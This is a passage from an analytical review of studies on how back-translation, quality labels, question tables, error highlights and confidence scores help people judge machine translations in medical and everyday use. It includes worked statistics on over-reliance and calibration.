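These figures appear to be in hundredths, so 19.6 would be 0.196 on a scale from −1 to 1. A physician who always reported a confidence of 4 would score 0.112 by getting 57% of decisions right, and 0.196 by getting 62% right. Giving patients every translation would have been the right decision 54% of the time. Giving them only the translations with the top label would have been right for 19 of the 28, or 68%, so physicians who saw the labels may have made the right decision less often than if they had just followed this rule.

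Seeing the sentences a second time probably doesn't explain the gain, because the back-translation group also saw them twice and hardly improved. However, 3.3 of the 11 points between the groups at the end were already there before anyone saw a signal.

### Sentences that could harm a patient

Back-translation did much better on the dangerous errors. Mehandru and colleagues list seven sentences with the share of physicians who decided correctly:

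| Instruction, shortened | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |
| You fainted because of a "vasovagal response" | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Don't drink or drive after taking Norco, a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
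| Take two antibiotics at these doses for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, with a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The epilepsy instruction recommended a one-week "clonazepam bridge", a short course of one drug to cover the patient until the others take effect. A human translator put the Chinese version into English as "Clonazepam-am-bridge", and its diagnosis as "seizure of seizure". One of the 35 physicians shown a back-translation would have given the Chinese version to the patient, compared with six of the 30 shown a label.

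Those six had seen the worst label. Mehandru and colleagues don't list the label for each sentence, but their counts put the only life-threatening translation in the bottom category and both high-risk translations in the middle one. The middle label, "Retains most of the meaning", sounds like approval, and 19 of the 30 physicians would have given the patient the sentence about the knee. Yet six of the ten translations with that label were inadequate. A physician who withheld everything below the top label would have stopped seven of the nine risky translations. The labels therefore worked poorly on dangerous errors partly because of their wording, which a designer could fix without improving the quality estimation system.

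Even a better-worded label wouldn't show whether the translation lost a greeting or a dose. A physician reading a back-translation can use her medical knowledge to decide which differences matter. When asked afterwards what they would want from such a signal, physicians mostly chose a yes-or-no verdict, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant error categories.

The sentence about ibuprofen is the exception. Its place on the list suggests that physicians should have withheld it. If so, more than two thirds of the back-translation group made the wrong decision. Perhaps the back-translated English looked fine, or they saw the error and thought it too mild to matter.

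### More careful, or better at telling good from bad?

Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the two signals complement each other, because labels help physicians decide to give a translation and back-translation helps them catch critical errors. Physicians who saw labels scored higher on adequate translations, and those who saw back-translations scored higher on inadequate ones. But the same pattern would appear if back-translation only made physicians more cautious, because they would withhold more translations, good and bad alike.

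Psychologists separate caution from discrimination by using two rates. Here the hit rate is the share of bad translations that a physician withholds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones that she withholds. Consider two invented physicians:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient physician | 50% | 20% |
| Cautious physician | 80% | 50% |

The cautious physician is right 30 percentage points more often on bad translations and 30 points less often on good ones. A standard measure of how well someone tells the two apart is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of bad translations withheld, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones withheld. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve: −0.84 for 20%, 0 for 50% and 0.84 for 80%. This gives a d′ of 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 for the lenient physician and 0.84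 − 0 = 0.84 for the cautious one. They are equally good at telling the translations apart, and differ only in how much doubt they need before withholding one. On the experiment's 28 sentences, the lenient physician would be right 66% of the time and the cautious one 64%.

Mehandru's team did not publish the real physicians' hit and false-alarm rates, but the averages give some indication of them. The back-translation group scored higher on the 13 inadequate translations but 11 points lower overall, so it must have scored more than 20 points lower on the 15 adequate ones (28 × 11 ÷ 15 = 20.5). Those physicians either withheld many more adequate translations or were much less sure about giving them.

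In one example from the survey, the original sentence told a patient that they had been in hospital because they lost consciousness after getting an IV. Translated into Chinese and back into English, it became "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The Chinese marks the loss of consciousness as something that has already happened, so the tense error came from the translation back into English. But a physician reading that English might fear that the patient would take the sentence as a warning about future injections.

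Awkward English like this may also have made physicians doubt the translator in general. After the experiment, those who had seen back-translations rated their confidence in using the system in clinical work at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for those who had seen labels.

Caution can't fully explain the back-translation group's decisions, though, because the physicians were also responding to the English they read. They withheld the antibiotic instruction 94% of the time but, if the ibuprofen translation was indeed inadequate, withheld that one only 31% of the time. Physicians who had only become warier would have withheld all kinds of translations more often, whatever the English looked like. The group may also have been good at separating serious errors from mild ones, which the scoring doesn't reward because it counts life-threatening and mild errors the same.

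The evidence that physicians got better at telling good translations from bad is stronger for the labels, because they raised the overall score on a nearly even mix of the two. With back-translation, physicians caught more dangerous errors but their overall score stayed flat, which is about what would happen if they had only become more cautious.

Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the signals but didn't test this. The result would depend on what a physician does when the signals disagree. If any label below the top one counts as a warning, the labels flag 69% of bad translations and 33% of good ones. Suppose the rates given above for the cautious physician come from using back-translation, and the two signals err independently. If she withholds a translation when either signal indicates a problem, she catches 94% of the bad translations but also withholds 67% of the good ones. If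 she withholds it only when both do, she catches 55% of the bad ones and withholds 17% of the good ones.

### When most translations are harmless

An unusually high share of the translations in the experiment, 13 of 28 (46%), were inadequate. The researchers had chosen complex sentences and words with several meanings. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) gives more typical rates. It examined 647 sentences from 100 emergency department instructions and found that 19% of the Chinese translations and 8% of the Spanish ones were inaccurate. Errors with the potential for significant harm appeared in 8% of the Chinese and 2% of the Spanish sentences, whereas 32% of the translations in the experiment carried at least a moderate risk.

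One of the worst errors was a mistranslation of "hold". A clinician had told a patient to hold their kidney medicine, meaning to stop taking it, until they could speak to their kidney doctor. The Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it.

A warning is less likely to be correct when errors are rarer. In the experiment, 9 of the 14 translations below the top label (64%) were inadequate. If the labels caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates for Khoong's Chinese sentences, only 33% of the translations with a warning would be inadequate, so a physician who withheld them all would withhold about twice as many adequate translations as inadequate ones.

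Caution also has greater drawbacks. The next table shows what would happen if the two invented physicians each judged 1,000 translations. Their hit rates now apply to harmful translations and their false-alarm rates to harmless ones.

| Harmful translations | Harmful ones given to patients (lenient / cautious) | Harmless ones withheld (lenient / cautious) | Extra harmless ones withheld per extra harmful one caught |
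|---|---|---|---|
| 32%, as in the experiment | 160 / 64 | 136 / 340 | 2 |
| 8%, as in Chinese in 2019 | 40 / 16 | 184 / 460 | 11.5 |
| 2%, as in Spanish in 2019 | 10 / 4 | 196 / 490 | 49 |

With the experiment's mix of harmful and harmless translations, caution is the better choice if giving a patient a harmful translation is more than about twice as bad as withholding a harmless one. At the rate of harmful translations for Spanish, it has to be 49 times as bad. The difference may be that large for an antibiotic dose, but it is unlikely to be for a clinic's opening hours.

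The calculation assumes that both physicians keep the same habits when errors become rare. A physician who sees one good back-translation after another would probably become less cautious, and so withhold fewer harmless translations but hand over more harmful ones.

Withholding a translation also does more harm in a hospital than in the experiment, where an interpreter had already explained everything. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. A professional translation often takes days, so the patient may go home with English instructions that nobody in the family can read.

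False alarms are more disruptive when physicians hand over a whole instruction, as they normally do. Khoong's instructions averaged six or seven sentences. If each harmless sentence has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless six-sentence instruction has only a 26% chance of raising none. If the chance for each sentence is 50%, the instruction has less than a 2% chance of raising none.

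A physician can avoid some of this burden by treating sentences differently depending on their content. Khoong and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in 16% of the Chinese sentences about medication and in none of the 23 greetings. She can also correct the English before translating it, since sentences with spelling or grammar problems had 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in both languages. For example, the antibiotic instruction in the experiment told the patient to "START taking and Doxycycline". Deleting "and" would have been easier than deciding what to do about the Chinese translation.

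### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Studies of newer systems find low error rates for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), physicians and medical interpreters reviewed 100 real instructions translated by Claude Sonnet 3.5. One reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the team decided the term was acceptable, which left no unacceptable translations. With a sample of 100, the true rate of unacceptable translations could still be as high as about 3%.

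*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but were less accurate in Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6% or less. An earlier conference poster, Khoong's *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, puts accuracy in Chinese at 94.6% for GPT and 89.5% for Google Translate, the latter up from 81% in 2019.

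Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, found far more errors in Chinese. They tested a specialised neural translation system because the hospital's informatics leaders feared that a language model might make things up. Translators who didn't know the source of each version scored 148 sections from 34 discharge instructions from a children's hospital. The table shows how many sections had an error that could delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

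| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

These percentages look worse than Kong's partly because each section is 30 to 80 words long and a possible delay in care counts as an error. A physician who withholds a Chinese translation and orders a professional one lowers the risk, but by these standards one section in five of the professional version may still have a consequential mistake.

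Language models also do badly in some less widely used languages. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the overall quality of ChatGPT-4o's Armenian translations at 2.4 out of 5, against 3.6 for professional ones. When linguists corrected the AI's version, the rating rose to 3.9. Across six languages, correcting an AI translation took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. US rules require a qualified human to review machine translations when accuracy is essential. When a physician withholds a translation, having it corrected is better than sending the patient home with instructions in English.

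Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* that 46.6% of Google Translate's Amharic and Tigrinya translations of sentences from discharge summaries were inadequate. In Tigrinya, Google Translate repeatedly translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide". The share of inadequate translations is almost the same as in the physician experiment, but the researchers again chose sentences to get a variety of errors, so it isn't the rate a hospital would see.

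Wu and colleagues found no harmful errors when ChatGPT-4 translated four instructions into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and reported five from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. The sample is too small to rule out frequent harmful errors by ChatGPT-4. If one in five of its translations were harmful, a set of 12 would still contain no harmful ones about 7% of the time.

These studies report no harm rates for the most recent models. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 by having them translate 22 patient education documents into eight languages and back. Average similarity to the originals was above 0.92 out of 1 for every model. Using a different model for the back-translation changed the average by less than 0.001. Errors could still go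 undetected when the same model translates both ways, because a similarity score for a whole document would barely change if a single "not" disappeared.

How cautious a physician should be therefore depends heavily on the language. If the two invented physicians judged the AI translations that Martos and colleagues tested, the cautious one would withhold about 13 more harmless Spanish sections than the other physician for each additional harmful one she caught. In Somali, she would catch 11 or 12 more harmful sections for each additional harmless one she withheld. She would do even better to ignore the signal and send every Somali instruction to a translator.

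## Four kinds of feedback on a translation into Spanish

Unlike the physicians, who could use their medical knowledge to judge a back-translation, the participants in Ki and colleagues' study had no special knowledge of the subject. The study compared four kinds of feedback among 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance and wanting to share a machine translation of it with a Spanish-speaking neighbour.

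For each of 20 translations, participants chose between "Safe to share as-is" and "Needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw a signal and answered again. One person failed both attention checks, which left 72 people, or 18 for each signal.

Ten of the translations were safe to share, though five of them had a harmless flaw such as a misspelling. The other ten needed review. The researchers had GPT-4o plant the errors in correct translations. In six of the ten that needed review, it changed the meaning of a word or phrase. In the other four, it left something out, added something or changed the strength of a description.

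### What each group saw

Each participant saw the same kind of signal throughout:

- Error highlights: xCOMET-XXL, a quality estimation model, marked words in the Spanish as minor, major or critical errors, with a colour for each level. It marked 1.43 passages per translation on average. If it found nothing, participants read "AI did not detect any errors".
- Explanation: Llama 3, a language model from Meta, evaluated the translation in fewer than three sentences. The prompt didn't ask whether the text was safe to share.
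- Back-translation: This came from Google Translate.
- Question table: Llama 3 wrote the questions and answered them from the English and from Google's back-translation.

*AskQE*, by the same three researchers (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), describes how the question table is made. GPT-4o breaks the English sentence into short facts, and a smaller model removes any that don't follow from the sentence. Llama 3 then writes questions based on the sentence and the remaining facts, an average of 2.65 per sentence in the experiment. Having a model answer the questions directly from the Spanish worked less well in the researchers' tests.

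Suppose the guidance reads "Adults should take one tablet every six hours, for no more than three days." The Spanish wrongly has *dos comprimidos*, two tablets, and comes back as "Adults should take two tablets every six hours, for up to three days." The table might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the English | Answer from the back-translation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should adults take at a time? | One | Two | Blue |
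| How often should adults take them? | Every six hours | Every six hours | Orange |
| For how long can adults take them? | No more than three days | Up to three days | Blue |

The wrong dose is obvious from the top row, even to someone who reads no Spanish. But the bottom row is also blue, even though its answers mean the same thing. The program that chose the colours ignored differences in capitals, punctuation, spaces and articles, but not in wording. So the user still has to read the answers and decide which differences matter.

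A question can also supply the detail that the translation got wrong. If the Spanish had the right dose but said "children" instead of "adults", Llama 3 might still answer "one" to the question about adults. The row would then be orange, but the full back-translation would show the mistake.

### Decisions before and after the signal

Over-reliance here again means right decisions changed to wrong ones, and under-reliance means wrong ones kept, as shares of all decisions.

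| Signal | Right before | Right after | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Ki and colleagues consider the question table the most effective signal. The group that saw it had the best final results, but had also done best before seeing any tables. The back-translation group improved slightly more, by 11.3 percentage points compared with 10.6, and the two groups' final results did not differ significantly.

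The paper reports larger gains of 9.31% for explanations, 18.7% for back-translation and 16.1% for the question table because these are relative to where each group started. For back-translation, a rise from 60.3% to 71.6% counts as 18.7%. The paper's average gain of 8.32% is lower than all three because it is in percentage points and includes the highlights. Explanations gained 5.9 points, hardly more than the highlights' 5.4, but of these two gains only the one from explanations was statistically significant.

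The comparisons between groups are also less certain than they look. The paper's standard errors match a calculation that treats all 360 decisions in a group as independent, but 18 people made those decisions, and some people are better at the task than others. An appendix gives wider margins of error, which seem to treat each person as one observation. With these margins, the question table's lead over explanations is no longer statistically significant, and its lead over highlights is barely significant.

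Explanations changed people's minds most often. By the published counts, people who saw them corrected 51% of their wrong first decisions, slightly more than the 47% with back-translation. But they also abandoned 21% of their right ones, compared with 12% for both back-translation and the question table. People who saw highlights corrected the smallest share of their wrong decisions, 36%, and still abandoned 17% of their right ones.

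### Appropriate reliance as another name for accuracy

The paper also reports "appropriate reliance", the share of decisions that were right at first and kept, or wrong at first and corrected. These are all the decisions that were right at the end, so the measure is the same as final accuracy. The published counts give 64.4%, 68.6%, 71.7% and 76.9%, all within a percentage point of the accuracy figures. The two results are therefore not separate evidence that a signal helps.

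Elsewhere the paper uses the same term for confidence-weighted accuracy, which rose by 0.153 on average. Ki and colleagues compare this 15.3 with the 8.32-point rise in accuracy and conclude that the signals improved well-calibrated confidence more than accuracy alone, but the two numbers are on different scales. When a decision made with confidence c changes from wrong to right, its accuracy goes from 0 to 1, while its weighted score goes from −c/5 to +c/5. If everyone always reported a confidence of 4.5, an 8.32-point rise in accuracy would raise the weighted score by 2 × 0.0832 × 0.9, or about 0.15. So nearly all of the increase could have occurred without any change in confidence.

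### Why bad translations were harder

Participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones:

| Signal | Good translations judged safe | Bad translations sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without a signal, people caught about half of the bad translations, no better than chance. They were more accurate on good translations, partly because they were generally willing to share. They initially judged 61% of all the translations safe, when only half were. With explanations, they judged about 51% safe and were almost equally accurate on good and bad translations.

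The question table and back-translation made people better at telling good translations from bad, as well as changing how cautious they were. The measure d′ separates that ability from caution. Calculated from the published counts, it rose by about 0.7 with each of these signals, compared with 0.3 for explanations and 0.2 for highlights. People with the question table would still have sent their neighbour 31% of the bad translations.

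### Ratings of the explanations

Participants rated explanations, back-translation and the question table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. They were slightly more willing to use the table again (4.22) than the explanations (4.11), but with 18 people in each group, that is a difference of two rating points in total. These ratings would give a designer almost no reason to prefer the table, even though explanations led people to abandon right decisions much more often than the table did.

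One participant praised the explanations: "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Others liked being told what was wrong and how to phrase it better. But Ki and colleagues don't report how many explanations were correct, so it is unclear whether people abandoned correct decisions because the explanations were wrong or because they misread correct ones.

Llama 3 dates from 2024, and current models would probably find more of the errors. This could improve explanations more than back-translation, since explanations depend on the model detecting the error. The user would still be unable to tell which explanations were wrong.

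### Highlights for people who can read the text

Participants rated error highlights lowest for helpfulness, at 3.83, and highest for mental burden, at 4.94 out of 7, compared with about 4 for the other kinds of feedback. The highlights marked Spanish words that participants couldn't understand. One participant called the highlighting "so pointless" without knowing what the translation meant.

A tool could mark the matching English words as well. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) presents highlights that pair differing phrases in two languages, such as "national anthem" in English and *chant patriotique* (patriotic song) in French. The method removes a pair of phrases and checks how much closer in meaning the two sentences become without it. These highlights helped bilingual annotators find differences in meaning and serious translation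 errors. Someone who knows only English would see which phrase might be mistranslated, but not what the translation says instead. Ptakopět also marked English words, and its unreliable warnings mainly made users less confident.

Highlights aren't an obvious success among people who can read the target language either. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Some translators saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on a model of the same type as in the Spanish experiment, the translation system's own uncertainty, or human edits. The highlights based on human edits marked words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed.

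No type of highlight made the translators consistently faster. The effect of highlights on editing depended on the language. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, whereas translators into Dutch changed about a third less. Only three translators worked with each type of highlight in each language, so individual habits may explain some of this.

The clearest benefit was that translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a missing "not". But most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". Even the human highlights were not much more useful, so a more accurate error detector might not solve the problem.

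Highlights save more time when marking errors is the whole job. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave expert annotators translations in which a model had already marked likely errors. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of quality and little sign that annotators accepted the marks blindly. Experts can also disregard inaccurate scores. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), post-editors chose between several machine translations, each shown with a quality score. The scores ranked a mediocre system second, but seem to have had little influence on the editors' choices.

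People who know the languages less well may follow highlights more closely. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people with basic to fluent French recordings of French sentences, along with machine translations into English. Participants could accept each machine translation or replace it with a professional one. A language model then used the resulting English passage to answer a multiple-choice question.

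A correct answer earned 12 points minus a deduction for each replaced sentence, and a wrong answer lost six points. In a four-sentence passage, replacing one sentence reduced the reward to nine points, and replacing all four reduced it to zero.

| Signal | Questions answered correctly | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

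The highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often replaced whatever was highlighted. The researchers had chosen questions that the model answered correctly from a professional translation, so someone who replaced every sentence would have got them all right and scored zero. Scoring accuracy alone would reward people for sending everything to a translator. Only 15 people used each signal, but the result shows why an experiment should take unnecessary reviews into account.

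### Question tables on real errors

The planted errors probably made the question table look better than it would in everyday use. In *AskQE*, Ki and colleagues also tested the method on medical texts with real translation errors, which professional translators had marked. The answers from the two English versions matched exactly 43% of the time when the worst error was trivial and 38% when it was critical. With planted errors, they matched 68% of the time for misspellings and 38% for changed meanings. On real translations, many rows would therefore be blue whether or not the translation had a serious error.

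Instead of colouring the answers, a program can turn them into a score. For N questions, the score is the average similarity D between the answer from the source and the answer from the back-translation:

Score = (1/N) × Σ D(source answer, back-translation answer)

F1, one measure of similarity, combines the share of the source answer's words that appear in the other answer with the share of the other answer's words that appear in the source answer. In the tablet example, "One" and "Two" score 0, and the identical answers about timing score 1. "No more than three days" and "Up to three days" have two words in common, out of five and four, so they score 0.44. The average is 0.48. If the dose had been right, it would have been 0.81. But with ten questions, nine perfect answers and a wrong dose would average 0.90, so someone who saw only the average could miss a dangerous error that the table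 would show.

Ki and colleagues then simulated the decision to accept or reject each medical translation, without human users. The simulation matched the professionals' verdict in 75.75% of cases when it used the F1 score and in 63.77% when it used xCOMET's score. The higher figure seems close to what people achieved with the table, but accepting every translation might have done almost as well. Another version of the simulation, which set the threshold for rejection at five differing answers, was right 74.19% of the time, although it could seldom have rejected anything because the texts had only 3.40 questions on average.

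The method also works poorly for changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", and it depends on the back-translation preserving the error. Ki and colleagues think a good translation system is unlikely to hide errors, but Oksanen's farm manuals show that better quality scores don't guarantee that errors stay visible. In the Spanish experiment, GPT-4o planted the errors and Google Translate translated them back, so no system could undo its own mistakes.

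*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) used questions to evaluate translations of whole paragraphs, including literary ones. This method often matched or beat standard automatic measures. As with AskQE, this shows that the questions can help rank translations, but not that they help people decide whether to use one.

### Asking the person who reads the translation

The user doesn't have to rely on a back-translation if a reader of the other language answers the questions. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 174 English speakers, some of them native speakers of Hindi. The speakers recorded requests about health or everyday matters, and one of four systems translated them into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered up to ten questions about each translation. A bilingual person then marked the answers and scored the translation from 0 to 100.

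The senders rated how usable the translation was, first without help and again after seeing these results. Average ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 5. The ratings also became more spread out, which suggests that senders were distinguishing between translations and not just becoming warier of all of them.

The senders' final ratings correlated at 0.63 with the share of correct answers, 0.56 with the bilingual person's score and 0.49 with the best automatic measure. But the senders had seen both the marked answers and the bilingual score before giving those ratings, so the result shows which of the two they took more notice of, not necessarily which better indicated whether the message got through.

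This check needs a willing reader and a bilingual marker, but a simpler version needs only the neighbour. Physicians sometimes ask patients to repeat an instruction in their own words, a technique called teach-back. The English speaker could ask her neighbour how many tablets he will take. If he answers "two", she knows something is wrong, although the question and his answer may also have to go through the translator.

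## Confidence numbers and stated doubt beside AI answers

Asking the neighbour how many tablets he will take works only if he is there. A tool can also show how likely its output is to be right, either as a number such as 80% or in words such as "I'm not sure, but". The number can be well or badly calibrated. ParaScope's percentage looked like an estimate of this likelihood but wasn't one, and the physicians' labels came from a general quality score.

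### Where the numbers come from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. A tool can record the probability of the token the model chose. It can also calculate the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) explains why these figures can mislead in translation. Most sentences have several correct translations, and the model's probability is split among them. The same applies to rewrites. Suppose a model rewriting the Korean student's email gives "help" a probability of 40%, "assistance" 35% and "support" 20%. Whichever word it picks will look doubtful, though all three would do. Multiplying the probabilities to score a whole sentence lowers the figure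 further, since 15 tokens at 90% each come to only 21%.

Users can also ask the model how confident it is, which requires no access to its probabilities. Marashian and colleagues did this in a separate request and didn't tell the model that the translation was its own, in case that biased its judgment. But ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that a stated number may partly reflect the wording of the request.

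A third method is to make the same request ten times and count how many answers agree. This is easy when the answer is a date or a name. Ten good rewrites of an email may all be worded differently, so a person or program has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model that misreads "hold your kidney medicine" as "keep taking it" may do so all ten times.

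None of these methods directly measures whether a wording suits its reader. Word probabilities reflect what usually comes next in similar texts, and a common phrase can still be too stiff for a particular manager. Repeated answers show how consistently the model makes a choice. Only a stated figure can address the writer's question, because she can ask how likely a professor is to find her sentence polite. But the model can use only what she has told it about the professor, and the figure is hard to check. If seven in ten professors would find the sentence polite, 70% is correct for professors in general, but hers may still find it pushy.

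### How well the numbers match accuracy

Marashian and colleagues tested how well word probabilities and stated confidence identify errors in translations from English into five languages by two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3. Annotators had already marked the errors. On a scale where 1 means finding every wrong token with no false alarms, the methods averaged between 0.10 and 0.17, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for marking tokens at random. Stated confidence did about as well as word probabilities, but the two were almost unrelated, so a tool that showed both might often show conflicting signals.

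Some methods were much better calibrated than others. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points for entropy, 9 to 12 when the model chose a label such as "fairly certain" for each word, and 24 to 26 when it gave each word a number. But good calibration means little here because only about one token in twenty was wrong, judging from the score for random marking. A tool that gave every token 95% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help readers find the errors.

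Both models date from 2024. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions, and the models stated a probability for each answer. It used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103, and a person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the average score for picking one of four options at random and stating 25%.

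The Brier score also depends on how often a model is right, so a score worse than the random guesser's doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.25, which is also worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clearer evidence of poor calibration, because the model would have done better by stating 50% for every answer.

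Confidence numbers can also be too high or too low overall and still rank outputs usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least even odds of settling, and stated a probability for each. It then tried the 87 that remained after an audit. Across all pairs of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

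The multiple-choice questions and the conjectures did not involve translation or rewriting, where a text can be good in many ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that calibration is harder to measure for open-ended tasks. It also reports that training models on people's preferences may make the models' word probabilities less well calibrated.

### When a calibrated number helps

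Suppose using a good text gains b, using a bad one costs c, and rejecting a text gains or costs nothing. If p is the probability that the text is good, accepting it is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero when

p > c/(b + c)

If accepting a wrong output does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the confidence threshold for accepting is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. A translated greeting and a translated dose therefore need different thresholds, and a tool that labels everything above one cut-off as safe will be wrong for one of them.

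A confidence number changes decisions only if outputs fall on both sides of the user's threshold. Suppose 85 of 100 translations are good, and a user gains 1 (b) for each good one she accepts and loses 9 (c) for each bad one, which puts her threshold at 90%. Accepting them all yields 85 − 135 = −50, so without more information she should reject them all. If a calibrated tool marks half of them 95% and the other half 75%, she can accept only the first half and expect 47.5 good translations and 2.5 bad ones, for a gain of 25. A tool that marked all 100 as 85% would be just as well calibrated but wouldn't help her. The first tool wouldn't help someone with a threshold of 50% either, since he would accept everything with or without it.

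Small errors in a confidence number matter when it is close to the threshold for accepting a translation. Suppose a good translation gains the user 1 point and a bad one loses her 9, so that accepting is worthwhile only when the chance of a good translation is above 90%. If translations marked 92% are good only 87% of the time, she expects to gain 0.2 points from each one she accepts but loses 0.3 on average.

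Even perfectly calibrated confidence numbers don't show a reader which texts are wrong. Of ten outputs marked 80%, about two will be bad, but all ten carry the same score. If her threshold is 90%, she rejects all ten, including about eight good ones, and if it is 67%, she accepts all ten, including the bad ones.

To do better, she needs information about each text. Suppose a back-translation looks wrong for 70% of bad translations and 10% of good ones. A translation marked 80% that passes this check is good 92% of the time, which meets the 90% threshold. One marked 50% that passes is good only 75% of the time, so she should still reject it. She can therefore use the confidence number to decide which texts are worth checking.

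### Scores that changed trust but not results

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested how people respond to calibrated confidence numbers. Their 72 online participants predicted whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age and occupation. In each of 40 cases, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and a model's. Half of them saw how often the model was right about similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. Participants earned five cents for a right final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

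People who saw the model's confidence numbers chose its prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who didn't see the numbers chose it about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the numbers therefore made people's trust follow the model's reliability, but it did not make their final answers significantly more accurate.

The likely reason is that participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Replacing a low-confidence prediction with their own was therefore no improvement. When the model's confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers left to correct.

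In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) explain the result differently. They argue that people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one when both have the same confidence number. Any confidence number has this limit, but participants with better knowledge could have overruled the model when it was wrong.

The threshold above assumes that rejecting an answer is worth nothing. In the income task, participants who rejected the model's answer used their own guess, so someone who would be right 52% of the time should still have followed a model that was right 55% of the time. A low confidence number is more useful to a physician who can send the sentence to an interpreter than to a student whose own sentence would be worse.

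People may also become warier without acting on it. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written text about scientific papers. They trusted the AI less when a tool showed which of its claims the papers supported than when they saw ordinary citations, but the amount of text they changed did not differ significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of editing under time pressure.

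### "I'm not sure, but..."

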